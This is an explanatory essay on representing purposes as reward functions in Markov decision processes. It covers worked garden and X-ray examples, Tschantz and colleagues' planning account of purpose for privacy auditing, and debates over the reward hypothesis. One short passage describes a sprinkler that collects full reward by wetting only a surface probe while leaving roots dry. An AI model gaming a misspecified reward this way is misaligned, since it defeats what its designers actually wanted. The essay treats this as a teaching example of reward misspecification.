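# Modelling purposes as reward functions: what expected discounted reward captures of purposeful behaviour

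## What it means to write a purpose as a reward function

A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Decision theorists use reward functions to model purposes, as do researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from reward. The number represents how well the action serves the purpose in that situation. In these models, behaviour counts as purposeful when it maximises the expected total of the numbers, with later numbers counting for less than earlier ones.

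Some purposes, such as catching a train, are either achieved or not, and hardly need numbers. Many others can be achieved to varying degrees. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, give the example of marketing, which nobody ever completes because there is always more to do. They wanted a way to check whether hospital staff use medical records only for the purposes that the law allows, so they needed a definition of purpose precise enough to compute with.

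### The parts of the model

The standard model of an environment in which an agent acts step by step is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts, and a garden bed can illustrate them all.

At each step the bed is in one of two *states*, moist or dry, and the gardener takes one of two *actions*, watering or waiting. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for every current state and action. Watering always makes the bed moist at the next step. If the gardener waits, a moist bed dries out with probability 0.5 and a dry bed stays dry.

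A step can be an hour or a week. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) let a step be any stage at which the agent makes a decision, and their examples of actions range from setting the voltage in a robot's motor to choosing whether to go to graduate school. In a Markov process, the chance of the next state must depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto advise treating this as a requirement on how the modeller defines the states, each of which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If a bed that has been dry for three weeks soaks up water more slowly than one that dried out this morning, the modeller should split "dry" into two states.

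The fourth part is the *reward function*, written r(s, a) for the reward of taking action a in state s. The purpose here is "keep the bed moist", so the reward is 1 for each step that begins with a moist bed and 0 for each step that begins with a dry one. Watering itself is not rewarded, because a gardener rewarded for watering would go on watering a flooded bed. Sutton and Barto make the same point about chess. They argue that a program should be rewarded only for winning, because a program also rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when that loses the game.

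This reward depends only on the current step, which makes it a *Markov reward*. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) contrast it with a reward that depends on the *history*, meaning the full sequence of observations and actions so far. To compute such a reward, an agent would generally need to remember its entire history.

The last part is the *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number usually between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. The discounted sum of the rewards along one course of events is the *return*:

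G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a bed that stays moist for ever has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two effects of the discount factor γ. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when there is no last step, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours speed. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it comes after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it comes after 17. At γ = 0, the agent cares only about the present step. Tschantz and colleagues compare discounting to inflation and link it to people's preference for having things sooner. Murphy interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the process will end at the next step, so a gardener with γ = 0.9 plans as if there were a one in ten chance of losing the garden at every step.

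### Policies and their value

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. In the garden example, "always water" and "water only when dry" are both policies. Policies can also choose actions at random, with fixed probabilities, but that isn't needed here. Tschantz and colleagues say "strategy" instead of "policy", because they use "policy" for the privacy rules of hospitals and companies.

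The *value* of a policy from a given state is its expected return from there: the average over all the courses of events that might follow, each weighted by its probability. Nobody has to list those courses of events. The return has a simple structure, in that the return from now equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step. Taking averages on both sides gives the Bellman equation:

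V(s) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ t(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here a is the action that the policy assigns to state s, t(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and Σ sums over all possible next states. The value of a state is thus the reward for this step plus γ times the average value of the states that may follow. This replaces the infinite sum with one equation for each state, and with γ below 1 these equations have exactly one solution.

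For "always water", the next state is always moist, so the two equations are:

V(moist) = 1 + 0.9 × V(moist)

V(dry) = 0 + 0.9 × V(moist)

The first line rearranges to 0.1 × V(moist) = 1, so V(moist) = 10, which matches the sum above. The second gives V(dry) = 9. The value of starting dry is one unit lower because the first step gives no reward and every later reward arrives one step late.

For "water only when dry", a moist bed has an even chance of staying moist or drying out:

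V(moist) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × V(moist) + 0.5 × V(dry))

V(dry) = 0 + 0.9 × V(moist)

Putting the second line into the first gives V(moist) = 1 + 0.45 × V(moist) + 0.405 × V(moist), or V(moist) = 1 + 0.855 × V(moist). So V(moist) = 1/0.145, about 6.90, and V(dry) is nine tenths of that, about 6.21.

Two states and two actions allow only four policies of this sort, and the same method covers the other two:

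| Policy | Value from moist | Value from dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always water | 10 | 9 |
| Water only when dry | 6.90 | 6.21 |
| Water only when moist | 10 | 0 |
| Never water | 1.82 | 0 |

An *optimal policy* is one with the highest attainable value in every state. "Always water" is optimal. "Water only when moist" does just as well from a moist bed, which it never lets dry, but it is not optimal because it is worthless from a dry bed. An MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one optimal policy. If there are several, they all have the same value in every state.

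Comparing every policy soon becomes hopeless (twenty states with two actions each already allow more than a million), but there is a shortcut. A second form of the Bellman equation puts the best available action in place of the one that the policy assigns:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × Σ t(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

A policy is optimal if its values satisfy this equation, and those of "always water" do. With a moist bed, waiting once and then always watering is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9) = 9.55, which is less than the 10 from always watering. With a dry bed, waiting once is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is less than 9. So no single departure from the policy increases the value and, because the values satisfy the equation, no series of departures does either.

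Few real problems can be solved exactly. Sutton and Barto estimate that backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and that solving the equation for it would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Agents therefore approximate optimal behaviour, which matters to anyone trying to infer an agent's purpose from what it does.

Watering at every step is optimal in the garden example because the reward function has no penalty for using water or effort. This may also look odd, since few gardeners water that often, but a gardener who waters less presumably has other purposes besides a moist bed.

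Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of "7" means nothing by itself. The numbers get their meaning from the preferences they stand for, so the 10 is not an amount of something such as moisture or satisfaction. Suppose a moist step scored 5 and a dry step 3. "Always water" would then be worth 50 from moist and 48 from dry, and "water only when dry" about 43.8 and 42.4. Every figure has changed, but the policies are in the same order, so the new numbers express the same purpose. Writing a purpose as a reward function therefore commits the writer to a ranking of ways to behave, and only that ranking can be right or wrong.

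### Three assumptions

This mathematics does not show that an actual purpose fits the model. Using the model to represent purposes requires further assumptions, two of which Tschantz and colleagues state explicitly.

One assumption, the *step-scoring assumption*, is that a number for each state and action can capture how far a purpose is satisfied. It fails when satisfaction depends on a pattern across steps that the state does not record. For example, a gardener who sees only "moist" or "dry" cannot score the purpose of watering on every second step, because neither state records whether the gardener watered on the previous step.

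The next assumption, the *discounted-sum assumption*, is that adding up the scores, with γ shrinking the later ones, correctly measures how far the purpose is satisfied over time. It fails when a person with that purpose would rank two courses of events differently from how their returns rank them. For example, a gardener might mind one long drought far more than the same number of dry steps scattered over the summer.

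The *inference assumption*, conversely, is that if an agent's behaviour is optimal for some reward function, this is evidence that the agent has the corresponding purpose. It fails when different purposes call for the same actions. For example, a gardener who waters at every step may be keeping the bed moist or emptying a rain barrel before the frost.

These assumptions can fail separately. The score for each step may be right and the total still wrong, if the purpose depends on how the good and bad steps are spread. Even if both are right, an observer may still infer the wrong purpose. Planning does not require the inference assumption, since a planner starts with the purpose and works out the actions. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward, is likewise about how to represent purposes and leaves open whether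 anyone could detect them.

### Whose purpose the numbers describe

The same notation, r(s, a), may describe the agent's own purpose, what a designer wants from the agent, or an observer's guess about the agent's purpose.

Bowling and colleagues distinguish "subjective goals", where the agent that does the maximising also holds the preferences, from "objective goals", where a designer holds the preferences and has a separate agent pursue them. Even within a single animal, Sutton and Barto treat reward as external to the agent, although the animal presumably computes it inside its own body. They do so because the reward defines the task, and an agent that could change it at will would have no task left.

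The purpose that a designer writes down can easily differ from the one the designer has. Suppose that the gardener installs an automatic sprinkler and gives it a reward of 1 whenever a probe near the surface reads wet. A sprinkler that dampens the top centimetre of soil and leaves the roots dry collects the full reward. The gardener wanted to *keep the bed moist* but wrote down *keep the probe wet*. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives each purpose its own reward function, one representing the designer's preferences and the other a proxy, which the agent optimises because those preferences are too complex to specify exactly.

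If the written reward is only a proxy, an agent has reason not to interpret it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent treat its reward function as an observation about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind when writing it. For example, a probe reading may track conditions at the roots well enough in the clay bed where the gardener tested it but badly in sand, so an agent that knows where its reward came from can be cautious in sand. Their experiments suggest that this caution helps limit the side effects of a badly specified reward, but the agent must know, or assume, which situations the designer had considered.

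An observer's reward function is different because it may describe a purpose that nobody ever had. In the procedure of Tschantz and colleagues, an auditor writes a reward function for a purpose that the rules permit, such as treating a patient, works out what a person with only that purpose would do, and compares the result with the log of what the hospital's physician did. The reward function is the auditor's hypothesis about the physician's purpose. The auditor has to judge from the log whether the physician was treating the patient or, for example, sending X-rays to a private practice he owns.

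## The view that an action is for a purpose when it belongs to an optimal plan

Privacy laws often permit an action for one purpose and forbid it for another. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets hospital staff use medical records for a fixed list of purposes, including treatment and billing. Suppose two nurses open the same record, one to check a dose and the other to find out what is wrong with a neighbour. They have taken the same action, but only the first has complied with the law. Enforcing such a law therefore requires a way to decide what an action was for.

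In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) proposed that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)* (2012), they restated the claim, saying that an action is for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan that optimises the satisfaction of that purpose.

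The view was meant for two kinds of rule. An *exclusivity rule* allows an action only for listed purposes, as when Bank of America told its employees to look at customer information for business purposes only. A *prohibitive rule* forbids an action for a particular purpose, as when Yahoo undertook not to use the content of emails for marketing. Both kinds depend on whether the action was for a named purpose. If it was, the person has followed an exclusivity rule but broken a prohibitive one.

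Tschantz and colleagues review earlier attempts to automate enforcement. Byun and colleagues attached purposes to job roles, Jafari and colleagues to sequences of actions, and Hayati and Abadi to pieces of program code. Each method needs somebody to decide beforehand, by intuition, which purpose goes with each role, sequence or piece of code. The labels can also be too coarse. If the role of physician is labelled with the purpose of treatment, a physician who opens a record out of curiosity passes the check.

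### Why planning, and not success or necessity

An action can be for a purpose without furthering it. A physician who sends an X-ray to a specialist in the hope of a diagnosis, and gets none, still sent it for the purpose of diagnosis. Tschantz and colleagues therefore require only that the purpose had some chance of being achieved and that the physician was trying to achieve it as well as possible. Several of the earlier methods seem to have relied on the simplest test, which is whether the action furthered the purpose.

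Tschantz and colleagues found the distinction between an action's effects and its purpose in the work of the philosopher Richard Taylor. On their reading of *Action and purpose* (1973; first published in 1966), an action's effects are its actual results, while its purpose is only the result that the agent desired. Taylor explained at length why planning matters to the meaning of purpose but offered no formal model. Tschantz and colleagues also place their account close to that of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people form plans to satisfy their desires. A desire in Bratman's account corresponds to a purpose in their model, and an intention corresponds to an action that the agent plans to take.

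An action can be for a purpose without being necessary to achieve it. Suppose that a physician can reach a diagnosis only by sending the record to a specialist or by ordering an MRI scan. Whichever step the physician takes is for diagnosis, even though neither is necessary, because the other would do. A test of necessity is therefore too strict, since it would count neither step as being for diagnosis.

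The planning account uses a weaker condition, which is that the action must not be redundant. An action is *redundant* if the physician could leave it out, change nothing else in the plan, and still reach the diagnosis. Once the physician has chosen the specialist and not ordered a scan, sending the record is not redundant, because the plan fails without it. If the X-ray had already shown what was wrong, sending the record would be redundant. Tschantz and colleagues took this idea from J. L. Mackie's work on causation, in which a cause is a non-redundant part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the effect. They replaced causes with actions and the effect with a purpose.

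When a purpose can be satisfied to different degrees, an action is redundant if leaving it out would not make the purpose any less satisfied. For example, a second opinion that improves a diagnosis is not redundant, even if the physician could have made a diagnosis without it.

The order of actions matters too. In the example used in all three versions of the account, a hospital physician also owns a private practice with a new technique for reading X-rays. If he sends the practice a patient's record before taking the X-ray, he cannot be sending it for treatment, because the practice can do nothing with a record that has no X-ray. Sending the record after the X-ray has been added might be essential to treatment. This is why the account scores actions together with states rather than alone.

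Tschantz and colleagues define planning for a purpose as adopting a policy that is optimal for that purpose's reward function. They state, but do not defend, the assumptions that each step can be scored and that the scores combine as a discounted sum.

### The X-ray example

The hospital's auditor wants to know whether the physician's referrals to his own practice are for treatment. The model has six states. At the start the physician can take an X-ray, which scores 0. With probability 0.9 the X-ray is clear and he can make a diagnosis at once. With probability 0.1 it is unclear and he must send the record to his practice, which also scores 0. The practice's technique succeeds with probability 0.8, and he can then make the diagnosis. If it fails, nobody ever makes one. A diagnosis scores 12 by either route and leads to a final state with no further reward.

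He can also send the record when the X-ray is clear. This uses up a step, after which he makes the same diagnosis for the same 12.

The sensible policy is to send the record only when the X-ray is unclear. Tschantz and colleagues leave the discount factor open, so take γ = 0.9 as in the garden example. The values follow from the Bellman equation, starting at the end and working backwards:

V(clear) = 12

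V(unclear) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 0) = 8.64

V(start) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 8.64) = 10.4976

In the last line the first 0.9 is the discount factor and the second is the chance of a clear X-ray.

Now suppose that he sends the record every time. The value of an unclear X-ray stays the same, but with a clear one the diagnosis arrives a step later:

V(clear) = 0 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.8

V(start) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10.8 + 0.1 × 8.64) = 9.5256

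The needless referral lowers the value from about 10.50 to about 9.53, so the policy of always sending is not optimal. Sending a clear X-ray is therefore not for the purpose of treatment, though sending an unclear one can be.

In this model, the only thing wrong with the needless referral is the delay it causes. It costs no money, does the patient no harm and leaves the chance of a diagnosis at 98%. Without discounting, both policies would be worth 11.76 and the auditor would have no grounds to object. Any γ between 0 and 1 gives the sensible policy the higher value, so the verdict does not depend on the exact γ, although the margin shrinks to about 0.11 at γ = 0.99.

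Other comparisons do depend on γ. A physician who never sends a record, and gives up whenever the X-ray is unclear, has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 12 = 9.72, which is more than the 9.53 for a physician who always sends one. Yet the first physician leaves one patient in ten without a diagnosis, while the second leaves one in fifty. Always sending has the higher value only once γ rises above about 0.92. Neither policy is optimal, so the auditor's verdict is unaffected, but it would be strange to say that the physician who gives up serves the purpose of treatment better.

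The discount factor also determines how much a second opinion must improve a diagnosis to justify the extra step. Tschantz and colleagues assume for simplicity that a second opinion adds nothing, and note that an auditor who disagrees could change the model. At γ = 0.9, a diagnosis with a second opinion would have to score more than 12/0.9, or about 13.3. If it scored 13, sending a clear X-ray would still not count as treatment, even though the patient would get a better diagnosis.

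### Records sent after the diagnosis

A third policy causes more trouble. The physician behaves sensibly until the case is over and then goes on sending the patient's record to his practice for ever. Each transmission scores 0 and delays nothing, because no rewards are left to delay. The value from the start is still 10.4976:

| Policy | Chance of a diagnosis | Value from the start, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
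| Send only if the X-ray is unclear | 98% | 10.50 |
| Always send | 98% | 9.53 |
| Never send | 90% | 9.72 |
| Send only if unclear, then keep sending after the case is over | 98% | 10.50 |

The last policy is optimal by the ordinary definition, so its pointless transmissions would count as being for treatment. Discounting rules out wasted actions only when a reward comes after them.

To exclude the rest, Tschantz and colleagues add an action called "stop" ("do nothing" in the 2011 report), which has a reward of 0 and leaves the state unchanged. Because a policy always takes the same action in the same state, a physician who chooses "stop" once will keep choosing it.

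They then compare optimal policies in pairs by what each one does before it stops, assuming the same chance outcomes for both, so that the X-ray is clear for both or unclear for both. Suppose that, from every starting state and for every chance outcome, one policy does the same as the other except that it may stop sooner, and that it does stop sooner in at least one case. Then the longer policy contains redundant actions, and they discard it. They call a model with this stricter standard a *non-redundant MDP*. The sensible physician can stop as soon as the case is over. The one who keeps sending records does everything the sensible one does and then carries on, so they discard his policy.

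The rule can be applied by checking actions one at a time, without comparing whole policies. Tschantz and colleagues prove that an optimal policy passes if and only if every action it takes, other than stopping, has a value above zero, counting both its own reward and the discounted value of the best continuation. After the diagnosis, sending the record is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so it fails. Sending an unclear X-ray also earns no reward in itself, but it is worth 8.64 because of what may follow, so it passes. Replacing every zero-value action in an optimal policy with "stop" removes the redundant actions without changing the policy's value, so at least one optimal policy always meets the stricter standard.

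Because the repair fixes the score for stopping at 0, it now matters whether other rewards are above, at or below 0. In the garden example, scores of 5 and 3 expressed the same purpose as scores of 1 and 0, because only the order of the policies mattered. Here, adding 1 to every reward except the one for stopping makes sending the record forever after the diagnosis worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so a physician devoted to treatment would never stop. Whoever writes the reward function must therefore know which actions do nothing for the purpose, as well as which do more than others.

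"Stop" also fits a purpose like making a diagnosis, which stays finished, better than one like keeping a garden bed moist, which requires continued watering. Tschantz and colleagues mention that the modeller could allow stopping only in suitable states, though this would make the model slightly more complicated.

The definition still counts some useless actions as being for a purpose. Suppose that an X-ray takes one step to develop, and that in the meantime the physician can either wait or send his practice the record without the X-ray. Both choices score 0, take one step and lead to the same state, so both are optimal. Both are also worth more than zero because a diagnosis is likely to follow. Sending the record therefore meets the definition, although Tschantz and colleagues say that such an action could not have been for treatment. The physician can't "stop" while he waits, since stopping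 is permanent. To exclude the useless transmission, the definition would have to treat waiting as another way of doing nothing.

### When the answer depends on the alternatives

The X-ray verdicts agree with common sense, but Tschantz and colleagues also tried a case where common sense gives no clear answer. Some American regions keep a shared store of medical records, and Tschantz and colleagues asked whether a physician may read the record of someone who is not yet his patient, in case he treats that person one day.

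Reading the record would prepare the physician for one patient, while studying medical literature for the same time would make him slightly better at treating everyone. On this view, reading is for treatment if it belongs to an optimal plan for treatment, which depends on how likely the patient is to turn up. In the model, the physician remembers only his last two or three actions, and the shared store holds one patient for each action he can remember. Suppose he remembers two actions, each of the two patients on file has a 1% chance of being next, and there is a 95% chance that the next patient is somebody else. Studying helps in 97% of cases and reading one record in 1%, so reading is optimal only if it improves treatment at least 97 times as much as studying does. If the chance for each patient on file is 1 in 10,000, the factor rises to about 9,700.

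Most of the 33 versions of the model run on a computer agreed closely with this calculation, but two did not. In those two, treating a patient without preparation scored very little and the discount factor was high, and the required improvement fell to about three quarters of the usual figure. The optimal physician would then leave a patient waiting while reading the records of people who might come later, because treating someone without preparation was worth less than the expected gain from preparing. A hospital would presumably conclude that the values chosen for the model were wrong.

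Tschantz and colleagues suggest that a compliance officer could turn the results of such calculations into a simple instruction, such as not to read a stranger's record without some reason to think the stranger is much more likely than average to need care. They do not expect physicians to do the calculations at the bedside.

### What people understand by "purpose"

An account of purpose meant for enforcing rules should match what people take the rules to mean. Tschantz and colleagues tested theirs with an online survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid 50 cents each. Participants read a rule that a hospital would share a patient's record with an outside specialist only for the purpose of treating that patient. They then read four short stories, in random order, about a case worker who shares a record as part of a plan. The plan's sole goal was to treat the patient in two stories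 and to cut the hospital's costs in the other two. Within each pair, the specialist succeeded in treating the patient in one story and failed in the other.

The researchers received 207 completed surveys. They discarded 20 because the participant had got more than one of the eight factual questions about the stories wrong, which left 187. The answers to whether the case worker had obeyed the rule were as follows:

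| Goal of the plan | Result of treatment | Obeyed | Broke the rule | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Success | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Treatment | Failure | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Lower costs | Success | 24% | 71% | 5% |
| Lower costs | Failure | 17% | 79% | 5% |

The rival accounts differ on the two middle rows. If an action is for a purpose when it furthers that purpose, then the case worker who planned treatment and failed broke the rule, and the one who wanted to save money but happened to get the patient treated obeyed it. Most participants said the opposite in both stories. When the worker planned treatment, whether it succeeded made almost no difference to their answers. When the worker planned to save money, 71% said the worker broke the rule even though the treatment succeeded.

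When the plan was to cut costs, the treatment's success raised the share of participants who said the rule had been obeyed from 17% to 24%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.027). But success made no significant difference when the researchers asked whether the case worker had shared the record *for the purpose of treatment*. Some participants may simply have been more forgiving when the treatment worked.

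The 17% are harder to explain, because on either account a case worker who neither planned treatment nor achieved it broke the rule. Some participants wrote that a case worker who *was* planning treatment would have shared the record. Tschantz and colleagues took this as a sign of a third view, on which an action is for a purpose if someone planning for that purpose would take it, whatever the actual person had in mind. They couldn't test it, because the stories didn't make clear whether sharing the record was a good way to treat the patient. The third view is closer to what an auditor can check, because the hospital's log records actions but not plans.

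The wording of the survey favoured the planning account. Every story mentioned a plan and its goal, and Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that this made participants think about how plans relate to purposes. Without this prompt, people might have judged by results. The stories also explained how sharing a record could lead to treatment but not how it could lower costs. In a trial run with ten people, one participant held that the record was for treatment even in the cost-cutting stories, because merely sending it to a specialist would save the hospital nothing. The researchers kept the wording for the main survey.

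Other research suggests that the answers might depend on whether the purpose is good or bad. Experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe and others have found that people tend to call a bad result intended even when the person did not act in order to bring it about, but tend to call a good result intended only when the person aimed at it. Tschantz and colleagues accept that the cases with bad results conflict with their model. Their survey did not vary whether the purpose was good or bad.

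### Plans that fall short of the best

The survey results support the idea that purpose depends on planning, but the survey did not test whether the plan must be optimal. No story had a case worker who sincerely planned to treat the patient but chose a poor way of doing it.

Mistaken beliefs need not be a problem for that half. Tschantz and colleagues treat an MDP as a model that the agent uses to choose actions, so the MDP of a physician who overrates his practice's technique can overstate its success rate. His plan may be optimal under that model, and the referral would then be for treatment. An auditor who builds the model from the hospital's actual success rates would miss that purpose.

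Mistakes in reasoning are different. Suppose that, for the physician with a clear X-ray, a second opinion would raise the score of the diagnosis from 12 to 13. After a one-step delay, a score of 13 is worth only 11.7, so the optimal plan is to diagnose at once. If the physician knows all the figures but weighs them badly and sends the record for a second opinion anyway, he has not followed an optimal plan. The strict definition therefore implies that he did not send the record for the purpose of treatment, even though that was his only reason for sending it.

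Tschantz and colleagues conceded that their model holds people to an unrealistically high standard, but maintained that "the essence" of the account survives, which is that an action is for a purpose if the person selects it while planning for that purpose. On this looser version, the clumsy physician does count as treating his patient. But the looser version does not specify which actions a person with a given purpose would take, and the calculations above require this. Tschantz and colleagues hoped that a better model of human planning would eventually replace the MDP, and noted that nobody yet had a complete theory of how people with limited powers of reasoning make plans.

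## The view that every goal can be written as reward

The planning account requires a reward function for every purpose that a privacy rule might name, and Tschantz and colleagues assumed that each purpose has one. According to the *reward hypothesis*, every purpose does. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the hypothesis in 2004, and his textbook with Barto repeats it. The claim is that we can think of any goal or purpose as the aim of making the "cumulative sum" of a single "received" number, called the reward, as large as possible on average.

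Michael Littman, another computer scientist, often shares the credit. Bowling and colleagues put both names under the sentence in their conference slides. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021), which Littman co-wrote, calls it "Sutton and Littman's reward hypothesis".

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that researchers in the field use "goal" to mean both maximising return and everyday accomplishments such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. The reward hypothesis connects the two. If every step before arriving at the refrigerator earns a reward of −1, the shortest route has the highest return, so wanting to get there quickly amounts to wanting a high return. The agent need not enjoy the reward. In a 2023 discussion covered in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unraveling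 the reward hypothesis*, Sutton and Julia Haas, a researcher at DeepMind, distinguished reward from pleasure and pain.

### What the hypothesis leaves open

Sutton's sentence does not specify whose goal the reward represents. The word "received" fits both an agent with its own goal and one that pursues a designer's goal.

The statement of the hypothesis also does not define "goal", and Murphy notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on the definition. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of gambles over histories, and find that a Markov reward can represent the ranking only if it obeys certain axioms.

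Whether every goal can be written as reward also depends on which rewards are allowed. Suppose a gardener wants never to let the bed stay dry for three days in a row. Her record has a score of 1 until the bed first stays dry that long, and 0 from then on. If each day's reward is the change in the score, it is −1 on the day the score drops and 0 on every other day. The undiscounted rewards add up to the total change in the score, so their sum ranks histories as she does. The same method works for any goal that gives each history a score, which is why Bowling and colleagues call this version of the hypothesis trivial. But computing the reward requires remembering the earlier dry days. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate reach the opposite conclusion because they allow only a single number that depends on the current step. They prove that some tasks, including risk-averse ones,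 cannot be expressed this way.

Finally, there are several kinds of "cumulative sum". *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) mentions a sum over a fixed number of steps, a discounted sum and the average reward per step. Suppose that each step is a day, the garden bed starts dry, and each moist day earns a reward of 1. One gardener waters every day from the start, while another neglects the bed for a year and then waters every day from then on. Both average 1 per day in the long run. With γ = 0.9, the first gardener's return is 9 and the second's is practically zero. If we add up the rewards over ten years without discounting, the first gardener is ahead by 365, or about a tenth. Bowling and colleagues cover all of these cases by letting the discount factor vary from step to step, but somebody still has to choose which version fits the purpose.

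### The case for the hypothesis

The best evidence for the hypothesis is the range of goals that people have expressed as rewards. Silver and colleagues list weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and both cautious and adventurous attitudes to risk. A person can also supply the reward by judging the results, which covers goals they can recognise but not define. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go with a reward of 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had written separate objectives for openings, tactics and endgames. AlphaZero learned all three, and discovered new openings, from a reward that depended only on the result.

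Markov rewards are also convenient because, as Abel and Ho note, they suit dynamic programming, the family of methods that solve the Bellman equation by working back from later values to earlier ones. That is a good reason to use them, but it does not show that they can express every goal. Listing many goals they can express does not show this either, since there could still be one they cannot.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) presents the reward hypothesis as a way to organise thinking about goals, much as the expected utility hypothesis organised thinking about choice under risk. The reward hypothesis has led to many of the field's best-known results and algorithms. The paper calls it a dogma because researchers often presuppose it, and recommends staying open to other ways of describing goals.

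The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues point out that if he was right, and if every goal can be expressed as reward, as the hypothesis claims, then anyone who solves the problem of maximising reward has also built artificial intelligence.

### Reward and intelligence

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues propose that an agent pursuing a single reward, in a rich enough environment, would need most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence. The reward hypothesis is a different claim, that every goal can be represented by some reward. The paper is easy to mistake for a defence of that hypothesis, especially as Sutton is one of its four authors, and Silver and colleagues warn against this reading in a footnote.

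"Reward is enough" gives the example of an agent that receives a reward of +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, invent tools and eventually found a company, even though none of these abilities is rewarded directly.

Whether every goal can be written as a reward is a separate question from whether maximising reward requires intelligence. Even if some goals could not be written as rewards, collecting pebbles might still require intelligence. Keeping the garden bed moist can be written as a reward, but the optimal policy is to water at every step, which requires no intelligence. Silver and colleagues therefore rely on the environment being complex. They also conjecture that agents could learn intelligent abilities by trial and error, but do not guarantee how much experience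 this would take.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the proposal "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and criticises it for lacking specific evidence. This seems fair for Silver and colleagues' example of a squirrel, whose every ability supposedly serves to reduce hunger, because it is hard to think of an ability that could not be explained this way afterwards. AlphaZero is better evidence, though Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a board game is far narrower than the natural world. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) instead objects to the assumption that reward can be a single number.

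### A reward that copies the policy

One version of the reward hypothesis has a very short proof. Take any deterministic policy π, meaning one that never chooses at random, and reward the agent for following it:

r(s, a) = +1 if a = π(s), and −1 otherwise

An agent that follows π receives a reward of 1 at every step, so its return is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. No policy can do better, because the reward is never more than 1. A single departure from π k steps from now lowers the return by 2γᵏ, so any policy that departs from π in some state has a lower value there, which makes π the only optimal policy.

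This works for any policy π. "Never water" was the worst policy for keeping the bed moist, but if waiting scores +1 and watering scores −1, it becomes optimal, with a value of 10. Silver and colleagues accept that any behaviour can be encoded by some reward, but say their own hypothesis is meant to be much stronger.

The proof shows only that π has the highest expected discounted reward, and the reward may rank the other policies badly. Suppose π is the policy of a careful driver. Braking slightly late and steering into a wall both lower the return by 2, provided that the agent follows π again afterwards. A person who wanted to drive safely would not rank the two mistakes equally. When several policies are acceptable, there may also be no Markov reward that separates them from all the others, as Abel, Precup and colleagues showed for some environments.

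A more serious objection is that the reward merely restates the behaviour. To write it down, the designer must already know the right action in every state, so the agent has nothing to work out. Bowling and colleagues raise this objection to any definition of goals by behaviour, because it reduces the agent's task to executing a policy or expressing it in another form. Their own definition specifies which histories are desirable without mentioning the environment, so the agent has to discover how to bring those histories about in its environment.

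The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose the gardener moves to a plot where the soil stays moist by itself and watering washes it away. A reward for moist soil now favours waiting, but a reward that copies "always water" still favours watering. Abel and Ho describe a similar test in which psychologists move the water that a rat has learned to find in a maze. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, the psychologists take this as evidence that it had a goal. If it keeps going there, it may be acting from habit, which is the kind of behaviour the copied reward favours.

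Copied policies also combine badly. In another of Abel and Ho's examples, a rat knows one route to a big cheese and a small blue one, and another to the big cheese and a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. Adding up the rewards for following each route doesn't help, because where the routes part, each choice scores +1 from one reward and −1 from the other. Adding up rewards for the cheeses themselves gives the rat a reason to collect all three.

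The short proof shows that reward functions can describe any fixed policy, including a pointless one. The reward hypothesis can explain something about purposes only if someone can write the reward from the purpose without first working out the behaviour.

### Defining a task and training an agent

A reward function can *define a task* without the agent ever receiving a reward. The hospital's auditor, for example, used one to decide which referrals would serve treatment, and no physician saw the numbers. In reinforcement learning, reward is usually also a *training signal*. The agent receives a reward after it acts, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions with good results become more likely.

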